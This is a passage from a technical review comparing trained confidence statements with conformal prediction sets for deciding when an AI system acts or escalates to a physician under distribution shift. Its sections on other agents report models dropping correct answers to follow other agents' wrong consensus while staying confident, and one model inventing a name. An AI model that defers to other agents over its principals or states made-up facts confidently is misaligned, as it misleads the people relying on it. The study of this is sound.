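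Multicalibration is the equivalent for stated probabilities. It requires calibration within each of many groups that may overlap, or more generally against a chosen class of functions. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration carries over to a new population, mainly that some function in the class is close to the density ratio. A model calibrated separately on young patients and on nursing-home residents would stay calibrated as the balance between them changed. It might still be miscalibrated for nursing-home residents with kidney disease if nobody had included that group.

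### One rule for both approaches

Expected calibration error (ECE) and coverage rate are hard to compare, but both approaches lead to a decision to act or escalate. With self-reported confidence, the system acts when its confidence passes a cut-off. With conformal prediction, it acts when the prediction set contains only one answer. In both cases, the operator can measure the share of cases on which the system acts (its autonomy) and the share of those actions that are wrong.

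An error rate is hard to interpret unless you know how often the system acts on its own. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested two ways of building prediction sets. With one, the system never acted on the wrong answers they tried to induce, but even under normal conditions it acted on only 4.5% of questions, compared with 44.6% with the other.

In the easy-and-hard example, suppose the unweighted sets contain only one answer for 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and that this answer is wrong for 4% of all easy questions and 30% of all hard ones. The correct weights make the sets longer, so they contain only one answer for 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, and this answer is wrong for 1% of all easy questions and 4% of all hard ones. These figures are consistent with the coverage rates given earlier. The table shows the result on the even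 mix.

| Rule for acting | Autonomy | Wrong among actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence of at least 90% | 50% | 5% |
| One-answer set, no weights | 79% | 22% |
| One-answer set, correct weights | 50% | 5% |
| Stated confidence, with some hard questions let through | 79% | 22% |

Trained confidence and the unweighted sets separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. Trained confidence looks about four times as safe only because its threshold lets the system act on fewer questions. To raise its autonomy to 79%, the system would have to act on all the easy questions and a random 58% of the hard ones, and it would then make as many errors as it does with the unweighted sets. Weights can only change the threshold, because they leave the model's scores as they are.

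To compare the methods fairly, an operator can adjust each one's threshold until both act on the same share of deployed cases, then compare their errors. Matching the shares takes no labels, but counting the errors does. The share each method acts on at its original threshold is also worth recording, because an operator who doesn't know that a shift has happened has no reason to adjust the threshold and will get the error rate it produces on the shifted cases. With thresholds unchanged, the shift cut the share that the well-trained model acted on from 90% to 50%, while the share for the unweighted conformal sets fell only from 94% to 79%.

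## How much each approach loses on unfamiliar subjects

A real change of subject usually involves more than one type of distribution shift. When a model moves from questions about encyclopedia articles to graduate-level chemistry, the mix of easy and hard questions changes, new kinds of question appear, and signs that used to indicate a hard question may become misleading. Theory doesn't predict how much calibration a trained model will lose, and the bounds on how much coverage a conformal method can lose depend on distances between the old and new data that an operator can't measure. Estimates of both losses therefore have to come from experiments, most of which have used small or old models and tested one approach at a time.

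### RLCR outside its training data

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with RLCR on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested it on six other datasets. Its ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to an average of 0.21 on the other six. The alternatives had worse averages, with 0.40 for the model before any reinforcement learning and 0.46 after ordinary training, which rewards only right answers. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, averaged 0.24.

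The averages hide large differences between datasets. The last three columns of the table give the ECE.

| Dataset and number of questions | Accuracy with RLCR | RLCR | Separate classifier | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, obscure facts (4,326) | 12% | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| GPQA, expert-written science (448) | 42% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500, harder maths (500) | 45% | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
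| TriviaQA, trivia (2,000) | 61% | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K, school maths (1,319) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning (1,220) | 91% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

RLCR's lead over the classifier in calibration comes entirely from SimpleQA. On the other five datasets, the classifier was slightly better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.16 against 0.18. RLCR's advantage in ranking is more convincing, because its AUROC was higher than the classifier's on all six datasets, averaging 0.68 against 0.58. For a clinic that can reset its cut-off from a few hundred reviewed cases, ranking probably matters more than calibration.

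The model with ordinary training looks best on CommonsenseQA only because its uniformly high confidence happens to suit a dataset where it gets 91% right. Its AUROC there is 0.50, so its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A second classifier, trained on squared error, had similar luck with low confidence on SimpleQA, where its ECE was 0.06. On GSM8K it was badly underconfident, with an ECE of 0.63.

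Damani and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR then had an ECE of 0.10 on three maths datasets and 0.25 on five others, where the better classifier had 0.27. Without SimpleQA, RLCR's average on the others is 0.18 and that classifier's is 0.31. An average over a handful of datasets is a weak basis for choosing a method, because SimpleQA's obscure facts created RLCR's lead in the previous experiment and obscured most of it in this one.

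One variant of RLCR learned from 500 examples of a stronger model criticising solutions before the reinforcement learning. It was better calibrated than plain RLCR on unfamiliar subjects, with an ECE of 0.18, but its accuracy on the five unfamiliar datasets was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. Damani and colleagues read its responses and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding one line to the prompt, which told it not to do this on questions unrelated to maths, raised accuracy to 49.8%. It also raised the ECE to 0.21, which removed nearly half of the variant's calibration advantage.

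Other models had similar results on unfamiliar subjects but not on HotpotQA, the dataset they were trained on. An OLMo 2 model had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.20 on the unfamiliar datasets. A Qwen3 model had an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA and 0.17 on the unfamiliar datasets, so it was better calibrated on the unfamiliar datasets. With ordinary training, the two models had ECEs of 0.48 and 0.29 on the unfamiliar datasets.

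As on HotpotQA, the reward mattered more than the written analysis. Removing the analysis raised the first model's average ECE from 0.21 to 0.26, and adding one to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39.

Damani and colleagues found a symptom of overconfidence that an operator could check for without labels. If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 100%. They sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA and exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than after ordinary training. A clinic could run this check on its first nursing-home requests, but passing would not rule out overconfidence, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time at 95% confidence would also pass.

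### CALIBER on science, trivia and obscure facts

Finlay and colleagues trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 maths problems. They tested each model on 1,000 new maths problems, the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, 1,000 trivia questions and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every GPQA question 12 times and every other question three times. They also retrained the same models with RLCR and with simplified versions of other methods, so their comparison is fairer than one between papers. The table gives the ECE of the confidence the models stated after answering.

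| Model and training | Maths | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, ordinary | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B, RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

With CALIBER, the smaller model's ECE roughly tripled on science and trivia and rose tenfold on SimpleQA, where both models were right about 5% of the time. The larger model seems to have lost almost nothing on GPQA, but 198 questions are too few to be sure. Random variation in which questions were chosen could alone shift its measured accuracy by about three points, more than its entire ECE. The maths figures also look slightly better than they should, because Finlay and colleagues used the same 1,000 problems to choose which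 checkpoint of each model to report.

Good calibration on maths was a poor guide to calibration on other subjects. In the larger model, RLCR and CALIBER had nearly the same ECE on maths, but RLCR's ECE on GPQA was five times CALIBER's. RLCR's accuracy on GPQA was also only 43%, against 60% after ordinary training. CoCA-lite, a simplified version of a method that states confidence only before answering, is an even clearer case. In the larger model, its ECE was 0.023 on maths, almost the same as CALIBER's, but 0.190 on GPQA, 0.183 on TriviaQA and 0.756 on SimpleQA. CoCA-lite resembles the hypothetical model that always states 90.5% confidence. An operator could have spotted this problem before deployment because its AUROC on maths was 0.51, close to chance.

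Swapping CALIBER's two training targets made its calibration much worse on SimpleQA, which would have been hard to spot from the maths results alone. On maths, the 7-billion-parameter model with swapped targets had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER and an AUROC of 0.79, compared with CALIBER's 0.81. On SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.529, compared with CALIBER's 0.296. Matching the targets lowered the ECE on every unfamiliar dataset for both models. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the first confidence teaches the model to recognise difficulty from the prompt alone, but they haven't tested this directly.

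Reading its own work still improved the smaller model's confidence estimates slightly on unfamiliar subjects. Between the first and second statements, its confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and fell by an average of 3.6 points when it was wrong. Few of these changes would move an answer across a clinic's cut-off.

### Why very hard questions produce overconfidence

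ECE doesn't show the direction of an error, but on very hard questions simple arithmetic does. Some bins contribute overconfidence and the rest underconfidence. In an underconfident bin, the gap can't be larger than the accuracy, because the lowest possible confidence is zero. Over all the answers, underconfidence can therefore contribute no more than the overall accuracy, which gives

overconfident part of ECE ≥ ECE − accuracy

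On SimpleQA, the smaller CALIBER model has a calibration error of 0.296, and its answers are right 5% of the time. Underconfidence can account for at most 0.050 of that error, because confidence can't fall below zero. At least 0.246, about five-sixths of the total, is therefore overconfidence, and the model's average confidence must be between 25% and 35%.

On very easy questions, a large calibration error must be mostly underconfidence, because confidence can't exceed 100%. At least 0.21 of RLCR's 0.30 ECE on CommonsenseQA is underconfidence. RLCR is therefore mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA and mostly overconfident on SimpleQA, although its errors on the two look similar in the first table.

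That model's average confidence was between 22% and 46% on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 12%, and between 61% and 79% on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was 91%. Its confidence was lower on the harder dataset, but the difference was smaller than the difference in accuracy. Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern in their life-expectancy test.

Arithmetic determines only the direction of the error. A model could avoid the error by stating 5% confidence on every SimpleQA question, and it most likely doesn't because its training didn't prepare it for a subject where almost every answer is wrong. The smaller CALIBER model gets 78% of its home maths problems right, so it has had little practice with such subjects. The two RLCR experiments fit this explanation. RLCR's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.54 after training on maths and 0.34 after training on HotpotQA, where two-thirds of the training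 questions lacked a paragraph needed for the answer. Practice with missing information probably taught the model some doubt about facts it didn't know. It did not improve calibration on every subject, since the maths-trained version had the lower ECE on GPQA, at 0.10 against 0.16.

SimpleQA includes a question about who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The RLCR model gave a made-up name with 25% confidence, and its analysis included a remark that the person was not well known in the field. The ordinary model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. Both were overconfident, but only the ordinary model would have acted on its answer.

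The Brier score gives a rough estimate of how often a model is wrong but confident enough to go unsupervised. Every wrong answer stated at 90% confidence or more adds at least 0.9² = 0.81 to the sum of squared errors, so the share of such answers can't exceed the Brier score divided by 0.81. The larger CALIBER model scored 0.214 on SimpleQA, so with a 90% cut-off, at most 26% of its answers would be unsupervised errors, and the true share could be much lower. The same model scored 0.936 after ordinary training, so at least 61% of its answers must have been both wrong and above the cut-off. A clinic would be far safer with the CALIBER model, even though its ECE of 0.399 looks like failure.

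### CoCA compared with probes

Some of the evidence for an internal signal of correctness suggests reading that signal with a probe, without training the model further. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind ConfTuner, tested how well such a probe works on new subjects in *Confidence Before Answering*. Their own method, CoCA, trains a model to state its chance of success before it answers. The target is the model's success rate over several attempts, and the reward for calibration applies only to the words that state the confidence.

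The training data was maths, and the test questions covered maths, programming and factual knowledge. The probe was a small network trained on the frozen activations of a model with ordinary training. The table lists the expected calibration error (ECE) for each.

| Model | Maths, CoCA | Maths, probe | Code, CoCA | Code, probe | Facts, CoCA | Facts, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
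| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

CoCA and the probe were about equal on maths, and CoCA was better calibrated in seven of the eight comparisons on unfamiliar subjects. The exception was factual questions with the largest Qwen model, where the probe was better calibrated but CoCA ranked its answers better, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.64. A shorter CoCA training run with the same model had an ECE of 0.22 on those questions, which would cut the probe's lead in ECE from 0.05 to 0.01.

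The probe's worst result, an ECE of 0.71 on code, was mostly underconfidence, since the model solved 77% of the problems. The probe would have escalated many correct solutions but let few errors through. On factual questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, the smallest model's probe was overconfident. Its ECE was 0.46 and the model answered only 20% of the questions correctly, so at least 0.26 of the ECE came from overconfidence. An operator could not have predicted from the probes' performance on maths which kind of error to expect.

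Li and colleagues also trained a separate small language model to predict success from the question alone. With the largest Qwen model, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.07 on one programming test and 0.50 on the other. "Programming" is evidently too broad a label to describe a shift, and "medicine" probably is too.

When trained on code instead of maths, CoCA had an ECE of 0.09 on code, 0.14 on maths and 0.15 on factual questions. The probe's figures were 0.23, 0.22 and 0.49. So the result doesn't depend on training on maths, although the maths and code training sets both consisted of problems whose answers a program can check.

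One of the paper's tests explains why CoCA-lite did so badly in the CALIBER comparison. CoCA-lite applied every reward to the whole response. When Li and colleagues did the same to their 7-billion-parameter model, its calibration on maths improved slightly, from 0.12 to 0.09, and its AUROC hardly changed. On code, the AUROC dropped from 0.74 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The damage again appeared only on an unfamiliar subject. Because the full method doesn't apply every reward to the whole response, it would be unfair to count CoCA-lite's failure against it.

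CoCA, which estimates confidence before answering, ranked answers on unfamiliar subjects about as well as methods that estimate it afterward. On code, its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.67 for RLCR and 0.69 for a vote among several sampled answers. On factual questions, the vote was best at 0.75, followed by CoCA at 0.70 and RLCR at 0.67. Voting needs no calibration training, but on code it used about 2,000 tokens to produce an estimate, compared with ten for CoCA. With such an early estimate, a clinic could send a request to a physician before the system drafted anything.

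### Conformal sets across MMLU subjects

The largest test of this kind for conformal prediction is the evaluation of DS-CP by Lin, Li and colleagues. They used 10,000 six-option questions in 17 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. For each of the 272 ordered pairs of subjects, they computed the threshold on one subject and applied it to the other, aiming for 90% coverage. They repeated this for 16 open models, including Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral 7B.

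The paper plots coverage and set sizes but doesn't print the numbers. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had some pairs of subjects where coverage fell well below 90%, and for several models even the median pair was below 90%. DS-CP raised median coverage for all 16 models and made large shortfalls much rarer, with modestly larger sets. The pattern was the same with adaptive prediction sets, and results changed little across three embedding models and three classifiers.

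Lin, Li and colleagues read too much into a median below 90% when they treat it as a sign that the ordinary method can't maintain its guaranteed coverage under shift. With about 590 questions per subject for calibration and as many for testing, sampling alone typically moves coverage by nearly two points, so almost half of the pairs would fall below 90% even if all the subjects were alike. The pairs that fall far below 90% are much better evidence of a shift.

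The DS-CP paper doesn't settle how much of the improvement in coverage comes from the method's weights and how much from simply making all sets larger. Its evidence that DS-CP responds to the shift is that coverage rose most for the pairs where the ordinary method had done worst, and hardly changed where it had already met the target. But enlarging all sets could produce the same pattern. If larger sets caught half of the answers that the ordinary sets miss, coverage of 95% would rise to 97.5% and coverage of 75% to 87.5%, a gain five times as large, without using any information about either subject. The paper compares DS-CP only with the ordinary method at the same 90% target. A fairer baseline would be ordinary conformal prediction with a higher target, chosen so that its sets are as large as DS-CP's on average.

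The results are also limited because the models date from 2023 and 2024. The more accurate ones generally needed smaller sets. A model that gets more than 90% of every subject right could meet the target just by always including its top answer, and MMLU would then be a poor test of any conformal method. Meeting the target would be difficult again on harder questions.

### What the separate results can show

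No known study directly compares the two approaches by giving one model the same unfamiliar questions and measuring both its trained confidence and the prediction sets of a method that corrects for shift. *C-GRPO* (2026) comes closest, because it combines reinforcement learning with conformal calibration. It trains and calibrates a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with a coverage target of 88%, then tests it on increasingly different datasets, ending with GPQA Diamond. It reports that coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum even on GPQA Diamond.

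That minimum is easy to exceed because it allows coverage to fall by the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. At a distance of 0.5, the guaranteed coverage would be only about 38%. Coverage of 60% would be well above that but still be too low to be useful to a clinic.

Combining papers that share a benchmark does not fill the gap. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured stated confidence on an eighth of MMLU and reported an ECE of 0.325 and an accuracy of 42% for Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 0.045 and 81% for GPT-4 Turbo. The DS-CP experiments also included Llama 2 models, so the stated confidence of that generation was clearly a weak alternative. But the models in the 2024 paper had no calibration training of the RLCR kind, and nobody had calibrated them on one subject and tested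 them on another.

The methods also had access to different information. DS-CP had a batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject before setting its threshold, while RLCR, CALIBER and CoCA had no data from the new subjects during calibration training. The shifts differed too. MMLU's subjects share one format, but RLCR had to go from reading supplied paragraphs to recalling facts without any. It isn't clear how large either difference is, so there is no way to adjust for them.

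Even if both approaches were tested on the same questions, the published measures would not show which lets more errors through. Suppose each system acts unsupervised on half of the cases. If the conformal sets have 85% coverage, five points short of the target, the 15% of sets that miss the right answer could include all one-answer sets, on which the system acts, or none. Between 0% and 30% of its unsupervised actions would then be wrong. For trained confidence with an ECE of 0.21 and a 90% cut-off, the range is 0% to 52%, which contains the whole conformal range. Narrowing these ranges requires a count of wrong actions, which none of these studies of unfamiliar subjects reports for both approaches.

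## When the question stays the same and the model's behaviour changes

A clinic's calibration can fail even when the requests and the right decisions stay the same. Its software supplier might compress the model to save memory, or a second AI agent might start commenting on each request. Hu and Su, who studied the influence of other agents, call the effect a score-mechanism shift, because the model now gives different scores to the same question. The term also fits changes to the model's settings, such as compression. A conformal threshold is only a number to compare with scores, so it stops working when the scores change, whatever the cause.

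### Changed settings

Operators often change a model's quantization and temperature after calibration. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely outputs. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured the effect of calibrating under one combination of these settings and deploying under another. They tested eight small models on four benchmarks, using 12 configurations that combined three levels of precision with four temperatures.

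Changing the temperature after calibration can change which decisions a set includes. If the model gives an answer probability *p* at a temperature of 1, at temperature *T* it gives *p* to the power 1/*T*, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the clinic calibrated at a temperature of 1 and its sets include every decision with a probability of at least 30%. The model gives 60% to "approve", 35% to "order a blood test first" and 5% to "refuse", so the set holds two decisions and a physician sees the request. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model gives about 74%, 25% and 1%, so the set holds only "approve" and the system approves the request without a physician seeing it.

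The table shows average coverage across the eight models when they ran with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5. The target was 90%.

| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, hard exam questions | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
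| DBpedia-14, sorting texts into 14 categories | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

All eight models fell below the target on the first two benchmarks. On DBpedia-14, average coverage with mismatched settings ranged from 79.5% to 94.6% across models. Coverage was most stable on the fourth benchmark, MobileActions. Its average stayed within a few points of the target, but six of the eight models fell below the target under the worst mismatch.

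Raising the temperature can also reduce coverage, especially on easy tasks. A model that is nearly always right might have a probability threshold of 90% after calibration at a temperature of 0.5. An answer with a probability of 95% at a temperature of 1 has more than 99% at 0.5 but only about 76% at 2, which is below the threshold, so the prediction set would be empty. Something like this may explain the most extreme result on DBpedia-14. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the 4-bit weights and averaged over deployment temperatures, the worst calibration settings left one model with 22% coverage and another with 89%. They don't offer a theory of which changes will do harm.

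An empty prediction set and a set that wrongly shrinks to "approve" both count as coverage failures, but only the second results in a prescription being sent out.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantization can each cause the problem alone, but their averages don't separate the two. They fixed one setting in deployment but averaged over calibrations from all the other configurations. Of the 11 mismatched calibrations behind the 63.9% figure, nine used a different temperature and two differed only in precision. Temperature could therefore account for most of the loss. A temperature mismatch is also easier to correct, because an operator who knows both temperatures can convert the probabilities back with the formula above.

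A clinic that knows its model has changed can recalibrate with little work. The correct decisions for its past requests haven't changed, so it only has to run those requests through the altered model and compute a new threshold. After an expansion into nursing homes, by contrast, physicians would have to label new cases. But if a supplier changes the model's settings without telling anyone, the clinic won't know that it needs to recalibrate.

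For that situation, Doula and Mühlhäuser tested a cautious rule that computes a threshold for each configuration and uses the loosest. It restored coverage in nearly every case but made the prediction sets larger. Pooling the calibration data from all 12 configurations gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro. A pooled threshold is valid on average over the configurations, but it may not be valid for the single configuration that a clinic usually runs.

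Quantization may change a model's confidence scores more than it changes how those scores rank its answers. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave a Llama model the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16-bit precision and in a compressed format, and measured confidence by the probabilities of the words in each answer. AUROC changed by at most 0.04 in each of four subjects, which could be due to chance, and the order of the subjects by AUROC stayed the same. Earlier studies reviewed by Cacioli found that quantization increases calibration error, but recalibrating afterwards can help.

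Trained stated confidence may be steadier than token probabilities when the temperature changes. Temperature rescales token probabilities, but it can't rescale a written "80%". A higher temperature only makes the model more likely to write an unusual number or an unusual answer. This is inferred from how sampling works, and testing an RLCR or CALIBER model at several temperatures would give stronger evidence.

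### Other agents that agree on a wrong answer

Hu and Su calibrated four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. Coverage, the share of questions whose prediction set contains the right answer, was 90.0% on new questions. It fell to 73.9% when the models also saw other agents agree on a wrong answer. In one of the three runs, the right answer dropped out of the set on 19.8% of questions and entered it on 3.2%.

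These figures come from one threshold shared by all four models. With a separate threshold for each, coverage was 61% for Qwen, 72% for Llama, 74% for Mistral and 90% for Gemma. Without other agents present, Gemma and Qwen had almost the same average confidence in the right answer, so that confidence was a poor predictor of which model would maintain its coverage. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, coverage fell to 69.8%.

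Other models show the same tendency to change their answers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that, averaged over 23 models, one dissenting agent with a wrong answer changed 11.2% of the right answers on MMLU and 42.5% on SimpleQA. Models seem to change their answers more readily on questions they find hard, which are also the questions where a clinic most needs the warning.

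Hu and Su's 73.9% coverage is for agents that are always wrong, and real agents would usually be right more often. When the other agents agreed on the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%. If they always agree with each other but are wrong on a share *s* of questions, these two results imply overall coverage of roughly 94 − 20*s* percent. Coverage would meet the 90% target until *s* reached about a fifth. The true limit is probably lower, because agents built on similar models tend to be wrong about the same hard questions.

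Weighted conformal prediction can't restore the lost coverage. The questions and their frequencies haven't changed, so the density ratio is 1 for every question and the weighting leaves the threshold unchanged.

An operator could instead treat the other agents' messages as part of the input, which would turn the change into covariate shift. But if the calibration data contained no such messages, the likelihood ratio would be undefined, as it is for a new kind of question. Hu and Su add that there may be no fixed distribution of messages to estimate the ratio from. Adaptive conformal inference can be used without knowing why the scores changed, but it requires the right answer after each case.

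### The cost of recalibrating

Coverage returned to 90.0% when Hu and Su recalibrated on questions the models had answered under the new condition. But for a combined predictor that averages the four models' probabilities, the probability an answer needed to enter the set fell from about 10% to about 1%, and the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts only on one-answer sets would act on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when the models answered alone.

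Hu and Su describe this as achieving coverage by escalating almost everything. That is a fair description of the end result, but recalibration caused only a small part of the drop in autonomous action. With the old threshold still in place, wrong answers from other agents had already cut autonomous action to 9.2%, presumably because they left the models split between two options. Recalibration then lowered it to 3.6%.

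The more serious drawback may come when the other agents are right. The new threshold is the same for every question, so a clinic that adopted it would be as cautious about helpful messages as about misleading ones. If misleading agreement is rare, most of the extra escalations would be unnecessary. The clinic could return to the old threshold for the helpful cases only if it knew which they were.

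### Prompts, formats and stated confidence

An operator who uses stated confidence also chooses a cut-off under one prompt and may deploy the model under another. Small changes of wording seem to do little harm. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports robustness scores of 0.986 for rewording the request for an answer and 0.913 for rewording the request for a confidence. Smaller models did worse, particularly when they had to choose a verbal expression instead of a number.

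Confidence reports are much less consistent under larger changes of format. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of asking for confidence: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the choice format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero. The number correlated at 0.13 with the label and −0.07 with the choice, and the label and the choice correlated at 0.25.

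Under those scoring rules, passing makes sense only if the chance of being right is below two-thirds. Yet when the model stated a confidence of 90 or more, it passed on the same question 26.8% of the time. In those cases, at least one of the two responses must have been a poor guide to what the model could do.

The low correlations exaggerate the problem somewhat, because 87% of the stated confidence scores were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate. This clustering can also make stated confidence look stable in a rewording test. If a model writes 95% after every answer, its score stays the same when the prompt is reworded, but the score can't help decide which answers to escalate.

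Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is written. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, supplied answers to five open models and asked only for the probability that each was right. On trivia questions with several accepted forms of the answer, the models stated 11 points more confidence in the standard form than in the first listed alternative. Across all four datasets, they stated only 6 points more confidence in the right answer than in a plausible wrong one. They gave the wrong answer equal confidence in 46% of pairs and higher confidence in 22%. A clinic that asks one model to check another's drafts should therefore not reuse a confidence cut-off that was chosen using the checking model's own answers.

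Token probabilities, the usual input to conformal methods, also depend heavily on the prompt. In Kim and Kang's main experiment, the same answers had an average probability of 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced them. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the prompt changed the ranking of the answers as well as their average probability. No single threshold could suit both prompts. The experiment held stated confidence fixed, so it doesn't show that stated confidence would have been steadier.

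In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested whether training a model to express confidence in one way improves how it expresses confidence in another. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and a Llama model either to state their confidence in an answer as a number or to pick which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training on numbers reduced GPT-4.1 mini's expected calibration error on school maths from 0.75 to 0.04, but it did not reliably improve its choices between questions. Training on those choices did not reliably improve the numbers either. Training on both tasks gave broader gains.

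ConfTuner's models, by contrast, coped with a switch from percentages to words for expressing confidence. Models may handle a new scale for the same judgement more easily than a new kind of judgement.

### Whether a model can allow for its context

An operator sets a conformal threshold before a request arrives, but a model reports its confidence after processing the whole prompt. If another agent's message contradicts the patient's record, the model could lower its confidence for that request alone. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model that reported higher confidence when its prompt included a relevant encyclopedia article.

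The RLCR reward encourages this kind of adjustment, because the model's true chance of being right depends on the whole prompt, including anything other agents have written. A model trained on prompts that include misleading messages would be rewarded for learning how much to trust them. It could then escalate the doubtful requests and act on the rest, which a single recalibrated threshold can't do.

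However, a message that leads a model to a wrong answer may also make it confident in that answer. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had the same four models that Hu and Su used rate their confidence from 1 to 10. When a model gave up a right answer for the wrong one that the other agents agreed on, its confidence fell by only 0.46 points on average. Confidence fell by nearly a point for Qwen and Mistral and by 0.19 for Gemma, but rose very slightly for Llama. Few confidence cut-offs would catch changes of that size.

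Confidence fell far more, by 2.9 points, when all the other agents said they were unsure. So the models did use their context, but they seem to have responded to how sure the other agents sounded, which helps little when those agents are sure and wrong.

Token probabilities also show little uncertainty. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) found that when six open models changed from a right answer to a wrong one, they gave the new answer an average probability of 0.92. A conformal set built with a typical threshold would often contain only that answer.

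A model's confidence also depends on the kind of context it receives. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search made agents more overconfident, while a code interpreter reduced their overconfidence. Search results give a model more claims to base its answer on, whereas running a program can show that the answer is wrong.

These findings don't establish what calibration training could achieve. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *NOVA*, using models that answer from retrieved passages. Before any such training, adding passages that contradicted the correct one made calibration much worse but left average confidence almost unchanged. Adding irrelevant passages raised average confidence.

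Their method, also called NOVA, fine-tunes a model on about 2,000 of its own responses to questions with misleading or irrelevant passages. In each response, the model judges whether the passages are useful, then answers and states its confidence. The researchers kept only responses with correct judgements and confidence close to the outcome. The table shows results averaged over four models and four datasets.

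| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence training | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Instructions about misleading passages in the prompt | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidences only | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| NOVA | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Training on confidences alone did not help on average. Results improved only when the training responses included the judgements about the passages, which supports the idea that a model can learn to allow for its context but needs explicit training to do so. NOVA also did better than the untrained models on passages from a real search system, reducing ECE from 0.49 to 0.30.

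An ECE of 0.30 is still far too high for a clinic. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. NOVA's rule for contradictory passages would also need to change, because it teaches the model to set them aside and rely on what it has already learned. If a new safety warning contradicts an older guideline, the model may follow the older guideline.

Some kinds of misleading context are undetectable to a model, however it is trained. Suppose another agent summarises each patient's blood tests, and 5% of the summaries contain an error that the renewal system cannot detect. If every such error leads to a wrong approval and the system makes no other mistakes, the best it can do is state 95% confidence every time. If the error rate rises to 30%, its confidence will be 25 points too high, and nothing in any single request will reveal the change. A conformal threshold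 would miss the change for the same reason.

When the misleading text comes from other agents, the clinic can ask the model for a decision without their messages. The conformal score then comes from the same conditions as the calibration scores, so the original guarantee applies again, but the clinic gives up anything the other agents would have contributed. The clinic could also ask twice, with and without the messages, and send the request to a physician if the decisions differ.

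*CaliDist* (2026) uses a similar comparison to estimate confidence. It adds distracting text to a prompt and adjusts the model's original confidence according to how much the answer and the confidence change, since answers that change easily are more often wrong. The clinic would need extra model calls for every request. The method would also do little about a false entry in the patient's record, because every version of the prompt would include it.

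## Agents, long tasks and human oversight

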